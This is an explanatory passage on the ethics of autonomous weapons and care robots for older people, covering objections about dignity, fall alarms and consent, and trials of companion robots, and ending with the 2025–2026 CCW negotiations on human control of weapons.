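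Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped develop this objection, admit that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred or for pleasure, anyone who cared about motives would have to welcome the machines.

Another reply is that the relevant reasons belong to the person who deploys the weapon, just as they belong to the person who fires a bullet. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and merely carry out targeting rules that people have programmed. The ethicist Deane Baker likewise holds that humans always make the decision to kill. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon to destroy rocket launchers because they are shelling a town has acted for a good reason, and the weapon is only the means she used.

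This is persuasive as long as her reason applies to whatever the weapon hits. Her reason does not apply to a launcher crew that has surrendered, or to the well-diggers with their drilling rig. The ICRC similarly distinguishes a cause from a justification. The match between a sensor reading and a target profile explains why the weapon struck, but someone must still be able to say why it was right to attack those people in those circumstances. The longer a weapon searches and the broader its target profile, the harder it becomes to give that justification.

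Purves and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that their objection applies to a landmine clever enough to spare civilians but not to an ordinary one. The clever mine would choose whom to kill without having reasons, whereas an ordinary mine does not choose at all. They think the clever mine might still be the better weapon overall because it would kill fewer innocent people.

### Killing as a system

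Arkin presents atrocity mainly as a result of fear, anger and frustration. Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst atrocities were cold and well organised, and that removing emotion does nothing to prevent those. Their argument begins with the way organised killing sorts people into fixed categories. Once someone is in the enemy category, the differences that might have saved them, including their innocence, no longer count. Those who do the killing change as well. Renic and Schwarz use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how moral restraint weakens:

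- **Authorisation.** People stop judging an act for themselves because a higher authority has approved it.
- **Routinisation.** They concentrate on performing a task correctly and have fewer occasions to ask what it is for.
- **Dehumanisation.** They stop seeing the victims as people, and gradually lose their own sense of being responsible agents.

They argue that an autonomous weapon has the sorting built in, because it can recognise a person only as a set of data that resembles other data. Its operators defer to it as they would to the higher authority because it seems superior, and its speed leaves them few chances to object. This weakens restraint both in identifying targets and in overseeing the weapon.

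Renic and Schwarz say they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. Their closer examples include the Vietnam War, where American commanders measured success by the number of enemies killed and many soldiers treated anyone in ordinary local clothing as a potential enemy. They also discuss the American drone programme, which officials first justified as a way to kill confirmed senior terrorists. The standards loosened as strikes became routine, and Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

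In both examples, people selected the targets. This supports the claim that organisation can make people cruel without making them angry, but it also means the danger doesn't depend on machine autonomy. The argument applies at least as well to the reportedly hurried approval of Lavender's names as to a weapon that finds its own targets. It applies poorly to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Renic and Schwarz also accept that rules can restrain violence, and that the laws of war exist because individual judgement so often fails. The objection is therefore to systems that use broad categories and quotas and leave little time for doubt. An army could avoid some of these faults and still use autonomous weapons, and it could have all of these faults even if a human approved every strike.

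They accept Heller's and Baker's view that the machine only carries out human decisions but call it incomplete, partly because engineers train a learning system rather than simply programming it. Schwarz and Renic (2025) continue the dispute in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a contribution to a symposium on Heller's work.

### Whether fewer deaths would settle it

Someone can accept that killing by machine is wrong in itself and still think it is the lesser wrong. Purves and colleagues allow that a large enough moral improvement over human soldiers could outweigh their objection. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether it could.

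Suppose that human-operated weapons would kill 100 enemy soldiers and 20 civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill the same number of soldiers but only 10 civilians. The objections about dignity and reasons mostly concern the 100 soldiers, who die in either case. It would be very hard to tell the families of the ten extra civilians that their relatives died so that a human could make the decision.

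The example omits a third option, in which an operator with the same sensors approves each attack. If 11 civilians died under that arrangement, insisting on a human decision would lead to one extra death, not ten. The duty to reduce deaths supports autonomy only to the extent that removing the person saves lives compared with the best arrangement that keeps one. That benefit is probably largest in missile defence, where the targets are not people. In a town, where a person may notice that a fighter has dropped his rifle, removing the person could easily increase deaths. Without good evidence, the argument from lives saved is a reason for governments to conduct research and trials, but not yet to override the objections.

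### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

The ICRC based its 2018 reasoning partly on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty. Under the clause, people not covered by a treaty are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for new weapons or an ethical guide.

Opinion polls suggest that autonomy itself troubles people, although the ICRC accepts that polls are weak evidence of public conscience. In a survey published in 2012, 81 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 53 per cent opposed remotely controlled ones. A 2017 poll in 25 countries found 56 per cent against autonomous weapons and 24 per cent in favour. Opinion may have changed since these polls, which came before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza made drones and targeting software familiar.

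The ICRC's main ethical concern is human agency, meaning that a person's intention lies behind each use of force. In a shorter statement from the same year, the ICRC said that the intention of the person who activates a weapon must be closely connected to the results of the specific attack, and that it was not enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon. In the ICRC's view, moral responsibility and dignity both depend on this connection. The connection is weaker when the person is uncertain when, where and why the weapon will strike, so a weapon that flies for ten minutes raises less concern than one that circles for two days. Because the problem is the missing intention, it also arises with simple weapons such as landmines, where the person who lays the mine hands over the decision about whom it will kill.

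This reasoning does not rule out all machine autonomy. The ICRC treated the type of target as perhaps the most important factor, and regarded weapons that target people as a special case. It argued that concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility are strongest when a machine targets a person. A person's legal status can also change from one moment to the next, and the ICRC thought it highly doubtful that anyone could program a machine to recognise an enemy combatant. Even if someone could, the machine would attack anyone who matched its target profile, whereas a soldier may decide not to kill a lawful target.

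In 2018 the ICRC said only that ethical concerns would "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons that target people. Since 2021 it has held that states should prohibit these weapons, for legal as well as ethical reasons.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is imperfect. A weapon that attacks armoured vehicles will usually kill the crews, who can surrender and whose dignity counts as much as that of soldiers on foot. The ICRC recognised this problem and said that weapons aimed at objects might also need limits, depending on the danger to human life. It is hard to explain by dignity alone why a machine may kill a soldier inside a tank but not one standing beside it. The distinction makes more sense when practical reasons are included. A tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and is rarely civilian, and a commander can more easily send the weapon to a place where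 nothing else would be mistaken for a tank.

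## How care robots affect independence, dignity and human contact

A care device that lets someone wash, move about or live at home without help can also watch them, restrict their movements, nag them or leave them alone for longer. For example, a sensor that calls for help after a fall also shows when its user went to bed, and a robot that brings drinks removes a reason for somebody to visit.

The dignity of people receiving care may depend more on who controls the help than on whether the helper is human. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey quote a woman who told a British parliamentary inquiry that she had found her elderly husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, as the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that he could call himself might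 have spared him this, and the Sharkeys think some people would prefer a machine's help with bathing or using the toilet. They also warn that a lifting robot could make people feel like objects if carers used it to move them without asking.

A machine can also increase a person's independence without increasing their personal autonomy. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, define independence as the ability to carry out one's aims without other people's permission, help or resources. Someone who chooses to be a sailor makes that choice autonomously, but he depends on a shipping company to employ him. Many older people likewise make their own choices but depend on others to carry them out.

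Making a person more independent can conflict with respecting her wishes. A robot could refuse to fetch water for a woman with leg ulcers, so that she has to walk to the kitchen and her legs recover. When Draper and Sorell (2017) put a similar case to older people and carers in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, participants worried that the woman would become dehydrated if the robot kept refusing.

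### A fall alarm that its user wants switched off

Draper and Sorell held 21 focus groups with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The groups discussed invented cases, including that of Louis, a 75-year-old who lives alone with a robot that helps him out of his chair. He falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Recently he could not get up and lay on a cold floor for several hours. He developed a bladder infection and spent several days in bed, while his daughters-in-law took turns looking after him. They now want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. Louis refuses because he does not want them to rush over every time.

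In their earlier article, Sorell and Draper argued that personal autonomy should normally come before safety. Older people who can make their own decisions have as much right as younger adults to make mistakes. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than stay in a chair, a robot should respect that choice. Users may even have to decide for themselves what counts as an emergency. But a robot should refuse to drop its user from a balcony, since it cannot assess whether the user is competent to make that request, and it may sometimes have to report a fall that its user wants to keep private.

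The focus groups also tended to put personal autonomy first, unless there was a risk of serious harm. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall, whatever Louis wanted. Participants found it odd that a carer, even a mechanical one, could be in the room and do nothing. The most common compromise was to give him time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. He could also choose whom the robot called.

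The compromise removes more of the conflict than it may seem to. Suppose Louis falls 52 times a year and cannot get up after two of them.

| Setting | Calls to the family in a year | What happens when he cannot get up |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm off | 0 | He waits until somebody visits |
| Button worn round the neck | 2, if he presses it both times | Help comes unless he cannot or will not press |
| Immediate alert | 52 | Help comes as soon as possible |
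| Alert after ten minutes on the floor | 2 | Help comes after a short wait |
| Alert after ten minutes, which he can cancel | 0 to 2 | Help comes unless he cancels |

Waiting ten minutes instead of alerting immediately spares Louis and his family 50 unnecessary calls. They then only have to agree on whether he may cancel the other two calls. Most of the focus groups would not have let him. But a competent adult may refuse an ambulance, and accepting a robot does not seem a good reason for him to lose that right. The robot could ask him whether he wants help and treat silence as a yes. A person who lies on a cold floor for hours can become confused, so the robot should ask again every few minutes and call someone if his answers stop making sense.

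Louis's daughters-in-law have a reasonable interest in the outcome, because they did the extra work after his last fall. They may tell him what help they can no longer give. One British paid carer in the focus groups went further, saying that accepting the alert was the "bare minimum" for supporting him at home. If the alternative is a care home, his agreement is weak evidence of what he wants. Sorell and Draper put the burden of proof on carers who want to overrule an older person, which seems right for someone as capable as Louis.

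The information an alarm reports also matters. One man's family discovered that he played poker online through the robot and wanted to block the site. One older participant thought that relatives should hear about falls he could not get up from, but nothing more personal. A floor sensor could report such falls, whereas a camera would show relatives much more. Some paid carers feared that a robot might watch them as well as their clients. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) also discusses this problem.

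The participants discussed invented people, so someone who thinks that Louis should accept an alarm might still switch off their own. Draper and Sorell did not try to measure how common each view was.

### Deception and neglect

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, are much more pessimistic than Sorell and Draper. They think it is wrong to use robots as companions or to provide emotional care, even if the robots make people happy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

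1. People want to be loved and cared for, and do not merely want to believe that they are.
2. A robot can imitate care but cannot care about anyone.
3. A person who feels cared for by a robot is therefore usually mistaken about it, consciously or not.
4. Happiness that depends on this mistake does not give people what they want.
5. Anyone who intends the mistake is manipulating them, even if the aim is to make them happy.

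The first step draws on Robert Nozick's example of a machine that gives people convincing experiences of a better life. Most people would not want to spend their lives in it, because they want real friends and achievements.

The third step is the weakest. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that people can enjoy treating a robot as a pet while knowing that it is a machine, much as they enjoy a play. They cite research in which the sociologist Sherry Turkle and colleagues showed children how two robots worked and found that the children still thought of the robots as possible friends. This is a good answer for people who understand what the robot is, but it is less convincing for someone with advanced dementia, who may not be pretending. Even so, a relative who hands over a robotic seal without claiming that it is alive has not obviously deceived anyone, and correcting a person who takes it for an animal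 might only cause distress.

Sparrow and Sparrow's other main argument is that robots would reduce residents' human contact, whether or not they deceived anyone. In Australian homes for people with high care needs, staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs, so managers under pressure to save money would use robots to employ fewer people, whatever the designers intended. Residents would lose conversation as a result, because the people who wash them or clean their rooms are often their only regular company. Older Australians who lived alone spent more than 79 per cent of their waking time by themselves, according to a 1999 official report. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that robots could help staff lift people or carry trays, provided that staff hours do not fall, but they doubt that employers would meet this condition.

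Families may respond as employers do. Sharkey and Sharkey fear that a son who can check on his mother through a robot will visit her less often and feel less guilty about it. For someone who lives far away, a robot may instead increase contact, since the alternative to a video call is often no contact at all.

Both pairs of writers want older people to have a say. Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would question roboticists and their critics before voting. The organisers should ask them to compare robots with realistic alternatives, including shorter visits from human carers, because almost anyone would prefer a robot to no help. Robert Sparrow warns in a later article, *Robots in aged care*, that designers shape the options from which older people choose. This is a serious problem for a theory that puts the user's choices first.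 If a person picks a robot because the council has withdrawn its home helps, the choice does not show what they value. Proposals for a right to human contact are partly meant to preserve a real alternative.

### Designing around the work of care

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe starts from the work that carers already do. van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, argues that designers need to understand the values in health care before they introduce a robot into the relationship between nurse and patient. *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides on her method, divides the analysis into three steps:

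1. Describe the present practice, including who takes part and how it expresses the moral elements of care.
2. Describe the robot and what it can do.
3. Describe how the practice and its moral elements would change once the robot is part of it.

The moral elements of care are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. A nurse lifting a patient out of bed is attentive when she sees him wince and changes her grip. She is responsible for his safety and needs the competence to move him without hurting him. He can reciprocate by shifting his weight to help her or by telling her to stop.

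Suppose a hospital can buy either a robot that lifts patients by itself or a powered suit that the nurse wears, both of which protect her back. With the suit, she still holds the patient and can feel him tense up. The robot would need sensors to detect this, and somebody would have to decide how it should respond. Much of the nurse's attentiveness may remain if she stands beside the patient and talks to him while the robot lifts him, but probably not if she leaves the room. The method is useful because it distinguishes these practices, even though the hospital would record both as a safe transfer.

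However, a design method has little influence over staffing. A manager could buy the suits and then give each nurse twice as many patients. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft engineering thesis, Landuyt (2026) describes a significant disconnect between the technical logic of efficiency and the relationships that care requires. Engineers can reduce this disconnect, but hospitals also have to decide how staff should use the time saved.

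### Dementia and changing capacity

Louis could decide for himself, and Sorell and Draper limit their theory to people who can, but many people who receive care sometimes cannot. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats the capacity to decide as specific to a particular decision at a particular time. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice alone does not show that they lack it. A woman with early dementia may understand that an alarm button brings her neighbour, but not that a camera sends pictures to her son's phone. She may also be able to make a decision in the morning but not in the evening.

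A single consent form signed on the day the device is installed is not enough. The provider should discuss the device with the person receiving care when she is at her best, explain one function at a time, and ask for her consent again as her condition changes. If she cannot make a particular decision, someone else has to act in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes and looking for a less restrictive option.

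Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, show how much the right response depends on the person. A carer should not normally leap on an elderly person who opens a drawer full of kitchen knives, but may have a duty to restrain someone with severe suicidal tendencies. For a person with mild dementia who lives at home, even a warning might be inappropriate and irritating. A robot that detects only an open drawer would treat all three people alike, and so would fail the tracking condition.

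Restraint is a particular concern. A robot that blocks the front door every time a confused man approaches it might save him from traffic, but it would in effect imprison him in his own home. The law requires special procedures before carers may deprive someone of liberty, and a family could unknowingly bypass these by changing a setting.

A man with Alzheimer's disease may also forget that he is being monitored, and undress or talk about his children because he thinks he is alone. The Sharkeys suggest that a robot should ask before it enters a room and flash a light while it records. Neither measure protects someone who cannot understand the signal, so carers have to protect that person's privacy. The Sharkeys also propose deleting recordings by default after immediate medical use, unless the person agreed to keep them while still able to consent.

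Carers may need to reconsider monitoring that a person agreed to earlier. Suppose a woman agrees to a bedroom camera soon after her diagnosis, and two years later she hangs a towel over it every evening but cannot say why. She may want privacy, or the camera's light may be keeping her awake. If her carers took the towel down each night because she had signed a consent form, they would be ignoring the only objection she can still make. They should try to find out what bothers her, and a sensor under the mattress might be enough to show whether she has got up.

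*Granny and the robots* describes a smart home for one man with dementia, which Orpwood and colleagues reported on in 2008. Its developers had studied his behaviour and consulted his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker or taps if he left them on, but he could override it. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested he go there. If he approached the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to return to bed, and staff received an alert only if he left the flat. His sleep and continence improved. The case shows that a person with dementia can be kept safe without a locked door, but the system was carefully designed for one man, so it does not show how a standard product would perform.

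### Effects on mood

The best trial of a companion robot, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle and colleagues, 2017), tested PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The researchers randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. Residents in the first group had PARO for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same seal with its robotic features turned off, and the third had usual care.

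In video recordings, residents with PARO, a robotic seal, showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. But PARO did better than a switched-off version only at holding residents' attention and getting them to talk. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups.

The results with the switched-off seal suggest that part of the benefit comes from having something soft to hold, which a much cheaper toy could provide. They also weaken the claim that robots help only by simulating affection, although some residents may have taken the motionless seal for an animal too. Each resident in the PARO group had about seven and a half hours with the seal over the ten weeks. Because the trial did not include a group who received human visits, its results cannot show whether the same hours with a volunteer would have done more good.

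Sharkey and Sharkey had criticised earlier research for this omission. In a 2008 study, Banks and colleagues found that visits from Sony's robotic dog AIBO reduced loneliness in long-term care as much as visits from a real dog, but the control group had no visits. Novelty is also a problem. The director of one Japanese home said residents liked a talking robot called ifbot for about a month and then lost interest.

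Evidence on companions that use conversational AI is harder to interpret. New York State's Office for the Aging announced in 2023 that older people who used ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, had reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the reported reduction was due to the robot rather than to the attention that came with the programme or users' wish to please the people who gave them the device.

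In a larger experiment that did not focus on older people, Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to spend less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. An isolated 85-year-old might also respond differently, because they may have fewer friends for the chatbot to displace.

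### Effects on workload and human contact

In a survey of 860 Japanese nursing homes, reported in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, contrary to Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction that robots would replace staff. These homes also had less trouble keeping staff. Because homes that buy robots may be richer or better managed than others, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka used differences in the subsidies offered by Japan's prefectures, which made some homes more likely to buy robots for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. Regular nurses earned less per month in homes with robots, which the economists consider consistent with a lighter burden of care, though nurses who lost income might see it less favourably.

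*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) followed Japanese nursing homes over time. Homes that adopted robots tended to have more staff and keep them longer, and the relationship was strongest for monitoring devices. Staff shifted towards tasks that need a human touch, and the homes used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. Other improvements in the same homes may explain part of these associations. Japan also has a severe shortage of care workers and subsidises the robots. Where staff are easy to recruit, a company might use robots to cut jobs.

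In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright reports much less benefit from three robots tried in a Japanese care home during his fieldwork. Staff soon stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents could follow. Residents liked PARO, but one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it. Moving, cleaning, explaining and watching over the robots added to the staff's work.

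The two kinds of research are compatible. Wright studied one home, where he could see work that a survey would miss, while the economists compared hundreds of homes but relied on managers' reports. The devices also differed, and "care robot" is too broad a category for a general claim about labour. A bed sensor that saves a night worker from opening 30 doors needs little attention once installed, whereas a humanoid robot needs someone to run the session.

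None of this shows whether residents had more human contact. A home can employ more people and still give each resident less conversation, for example if the new staff spend their shifts on records or if the sensor replaces a nightly visit. Researchers would have to record how long staff and relatives spend with each resident and what they do. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a small study by Wada and Shibata in which care home residents talked to each other more after PARO arrived. A measure of staff time alone would miss this contact between residents.

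### Personal autonomy, which few studies measure

A robot can make a resident calmer without giving her more control over her life. For example, it may distract her from asking to go out. Similarly, a monitor can prevent falls and lighten the night shift's work while taking away residents' freedom to walk about unobserved. Researchers who measure only mood, falls or staff time would count both machines as successes.

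Among these findings, the fall in restraint use in the Japanese homes comes closest to measuring personal autonomy, because residents who are not tied down or locked in can at least move as they wish. Freedom of movement is only one part of autonomy, so researchers could also record whether residents decide when to get up, whom to see and who receives their data. They could also record whether residents can switch a device off, and what happens when they do. For people with dementia, researchers could observe how often carers notice a refusal and act on it.

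The effects of this kind of control can be measured. In a 1976 experiment in an American nursing home, Langer and Rodin encouraged residents on one floor to make more decisions for themselves and gave them a plant to look after. Staff told residents on another floor that the home would take care of everything, including their plants. The first group became more active and reported being happier. A similar experiment could give two groups the same robot and let only one group decide when the robot prompts them, watches them or calls for help.

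Even robots that obey may provide less control than they seem to. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that telling a cleaner where to put a chair is a small exercise of authority, valuable partly because another person takes the request seriously. A robot can move the chair but cannot give that recognition. This is plausible for someone with a friendly cleaner, but the man who waited an hour and a half for a urine bottle received no recognition from the people around him and might reasonably have preferred a robot.

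### Vallor on moral skill in care and combat

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned about how care robots affect the people who give care, as well as those who receive it. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she argues that caring for others develops qualities such as empathy and reciprocity, so a society that handed the work to machines would lose a way of acquiring them. She applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015).

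Her argument draws on Aristotle, who held that people become just or brave by repeatedly acting justly or bravely. On this view, moral skill resembles a craft. A daughter who bathes her frightened father learns by making mistakes when to hurry, when to wait and when a joke will help. A soldier learns restraint by having to judge whether he should fire when he could. Machines that take over these tasks also take away the practice. People who want to do right need this skill, although it is not the whole of virtue, since a person may know how to comfort someone and not bother.

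If Vallor is right, delegating decisions to machines leaves people less able to supervise those machines later. An officer who has never judged whether to hold fire is poorly prepared to decide when an autonomous weapon should hold fire, and a nurse who has only watched patients on a screen may not recognise distress that the software missed. This loss of judgement differs from the loss of technical skill that researchers have looked for among endoscopists, because a person could read every display correctly yet no longer notice what matters to the patient.

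There is little direct evidence. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow carers or soldiers for years, compare those who delegated more with those who delegated less, and find a reliable measure of patience or restraint. None of the studies of care robots above did this. Royakkers and van Est describe Turkle's related fear that people who get used to companionship without demands will find life with other people overwhelming. In 2015 they called such ideas speculation because there was little research on the actual effects.

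People can also learn the wrong things from practice. Someone who cares for a parent alone, day and night, may become more patient or may become exhausted and resentful. The nurse who was content to change the sheets presumably had plenty of practice. Soldiers can learn cruelty in war as well as restraint, and the angriest soldiers in the Iraq survey that Arkin used were the most likely to report mistreating noncombatants. Vallor allows for this, and thinks that carers need support to go on caring well and that robots could provide some of it.

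Relief from drudgery could therefore improve care if it gave carers more time and energy for work that needs judgement. The 2025 Japanese study gives some support to this, since staff in homes with robots shifted towards work that needs a human touch. But Wright's fieldwork shows that carers can end up spending the saved time looking after the machines. It is also hard to decide in advance which tasks are drudgery. Washing someone is heavy, repetitive work, but it may be when a carer notices a bruise or hears about a bad night. Laundry is safer to automate because it doesn't involve comforting anyone.

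The argument applies differently in combat. A family can keep doing some of the bathing and feeding because it benefits both the carer and the person receiving care, but nobody should fight a battle to preserve soldiers' moral skills. If a machine could safely do a task that now requires killing, the loss of practice would be a weak reason not to use it. Armed forces that expect people to supervise such machines would have to develop their judgement through exercises in which holding fire is sometimes the right answer. It is uncertain how well exercises can replace real decisions, because trainees know that nobody will die.

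## Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons

No treaty yet expressly requires armed forces to keep a person in control of an autonomous weapon system. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. A Group of Governmental Experts does the drafting. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired it from 2024 to 2026.

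### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most governments that want new rules support what diplomats call a two-tier approach. A treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapon systems outright and allow the others under conditions. The main disagreement is about which weapons to prohibit, and there are three candidates:

- Weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. Using them is already unlawful, so a treaty would mostly restate the law.
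- Weapons that people cannot adequately control, or whose effects they cannot predict. Supporters think that existing law implies this prohibition, but writing it down would give officials a test to apply before they buy a weapon.
- Weapons that target people. This would largely be a new rule, because it would apply even to a weapon that accurately attacked only enemy soldiers.

The Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want states to prohibit both unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complained that the experts had not addressed weapons that target people at all. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the UN human rights office supports the same prohibition and warned that without it, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly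 get hold of such weapons. A ban on state production might reduce the supply, but it would do little about software that turns a commercial drone into a weapon.

For weapons that remain lawful, proposals usually call for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Limits on targets, duration and area keep a weapon within circumstances its commander could foresee.

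A limit on the number of engagements reduces the harm a weapon can do when other safeguards fail. The hypothetical weapon described earlier matched 9 tanks and 10 other vehicles in the same area. If it could strike only four times before someone had to check the results and give a new order, it could hit at most four wrong vehicles instead of ten. This is close to what Roff and Moyes wanted when they tied control to the individual attack.

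### The draft of December 2025

The experts worked on a "rolling text", which the chair revised as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, was the basis for the group's last year of work. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Under this draft, states could not use an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The draft also made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for compliance with international law, and listed five ways in which states should provide it:

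1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
2. Make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
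4. Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
5. Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft therefore required human control but only recommended ways to achieve it. A stricter, earlier version from November 2024 would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The difference matters because a defence ministry can apply a prohibition when it decides what to buy, whereas a requirement about use falls mostly on the commander, who has to work with whatever the ministry bought.

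The term "context-appropriate" let the amount of control vary with the weapon and its use, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed. But it also let a government decide that its own circumstances required very little control.

In January 2026 the chair presented the draft to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the convention. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that most thought it a good basis for negotiations. Some objected that legal reviews, testing and training should be required, not just recommended.

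### What changed by September 2026

The group's report is officially dated Friday 4 September 2026, but delegates adopted it early on Saturday. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting where the parties discussed the result a week later. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report as the chair, the delegations and Human Rights Watch described it.

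| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 | Effect on the duty of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement | The duty remains, but nothing in the phrase ties the amount of control to the situation |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict | Arguments from human rights law have a weaker basis |
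| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No such reference | The duty is less clear for engineers, who make choices before any commander is involved |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No such reference | A commander has to consider only whether an attack is lawful |
| Unpredictable effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No express prohibition | The clearest rule against launching a weapon blind is missing |
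| Understanding | Capabilities, limits and expected effects are understood | Use and expected effects can be understood | Nobody necessarily has to have understood the weapon |
| Later changes | Human intervention before significant changes to the mission, and legal review of significant modifications | Neither safeguard in that form | Control established at launch or purchase can lapse |
| Production and transfer | States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | No such paragraph | The duty falls mainly on the user, not the producer |

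The main phrase changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so the word "human" no longer naturally describes both nouns, only "judgement". A government could argue that an automatic cut-out provides the control, as long as a person exercised judgement at some point. France read the report differently, saying it confirmed that humans exercise control over these systems. But Italy noted that the adopted text allows people to exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". If a general's approval of a whole operation counts as indirect control, the requirement is much weaker than the control over each attack that Human Rights Watch has asked for.

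Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase on control sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The first point is more important, because on that reading the phrase adds nothing to the law, whereas few supporters of a treaty ask for constant control.

Human Rights Watch describes the narrower legal scope as a move from all international law to IHL alone. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is arguably a little broader than IHL, since some human rights obligations continue during war. The CCW applies only to armed conflict, so neither version would have regulated a police drone.

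### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Human Rights Watch also lists these four properties among the cuts, but they were not in the December draft. Acheson reported that observers had complained in January that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing. Brazil's delegate said in September that every earlier version had included these three, but the December draft had not. Ireland said they were in the version of 5 June 2026. The group therefore seems to have restored them in the first half of the year and removed them again in its last week.

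These terms were probably removed in the last two days. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft, which he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Armenia thanked him for the draft's safeguards on reliability. The chair also mentioned a paragraph that was very important to many delegations but contained terms that others did not accept as agreed under IHL. He did not name them, but he probably meant the terms that were removed.

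Each property helps people control a weapon. A commander needs a predictable weapon to foresee what it might hit, and a reliable one to trust that it will perform in the field as it did in tests. An explanation of why it struck a particular object would help her decide whether to launch another. Traceability gives investigators the records to reconstruct what the weapon and its users did. In the case of the well-diggers' drilling rig, they would need those records to learn whether the weapon had confused the rig with a launcher or someone had entered the wrong target type.

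The report keeps a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. The chair said on 3 September that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text required only that it be possible. A ministry could satisfy this wording by producing a test file, even if no commander had time to read it. The requirement is also weaker than the Delft theory's tracing condition, which also concerns whether people can recognise their own responsibility.

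### What the other cuts do

Removing the reference to design and development matters because engineers may make decisions about civilian risk, such as where to set a weapon's match threshold. The adopted report still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, so it covers some of the engineers' work. But without the reference, it is less clear that the prohibitions and the requirement of control should influence that work from the start.

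Removing "ethical considerations" from the text probably changes little for commanders, since "due regard" required very little of them. It matters more in later talks, because much of the case against weapons that target people rests on dignity and human agency, and a government that wants to exclude those arguments can now point to a text that refers only to law.

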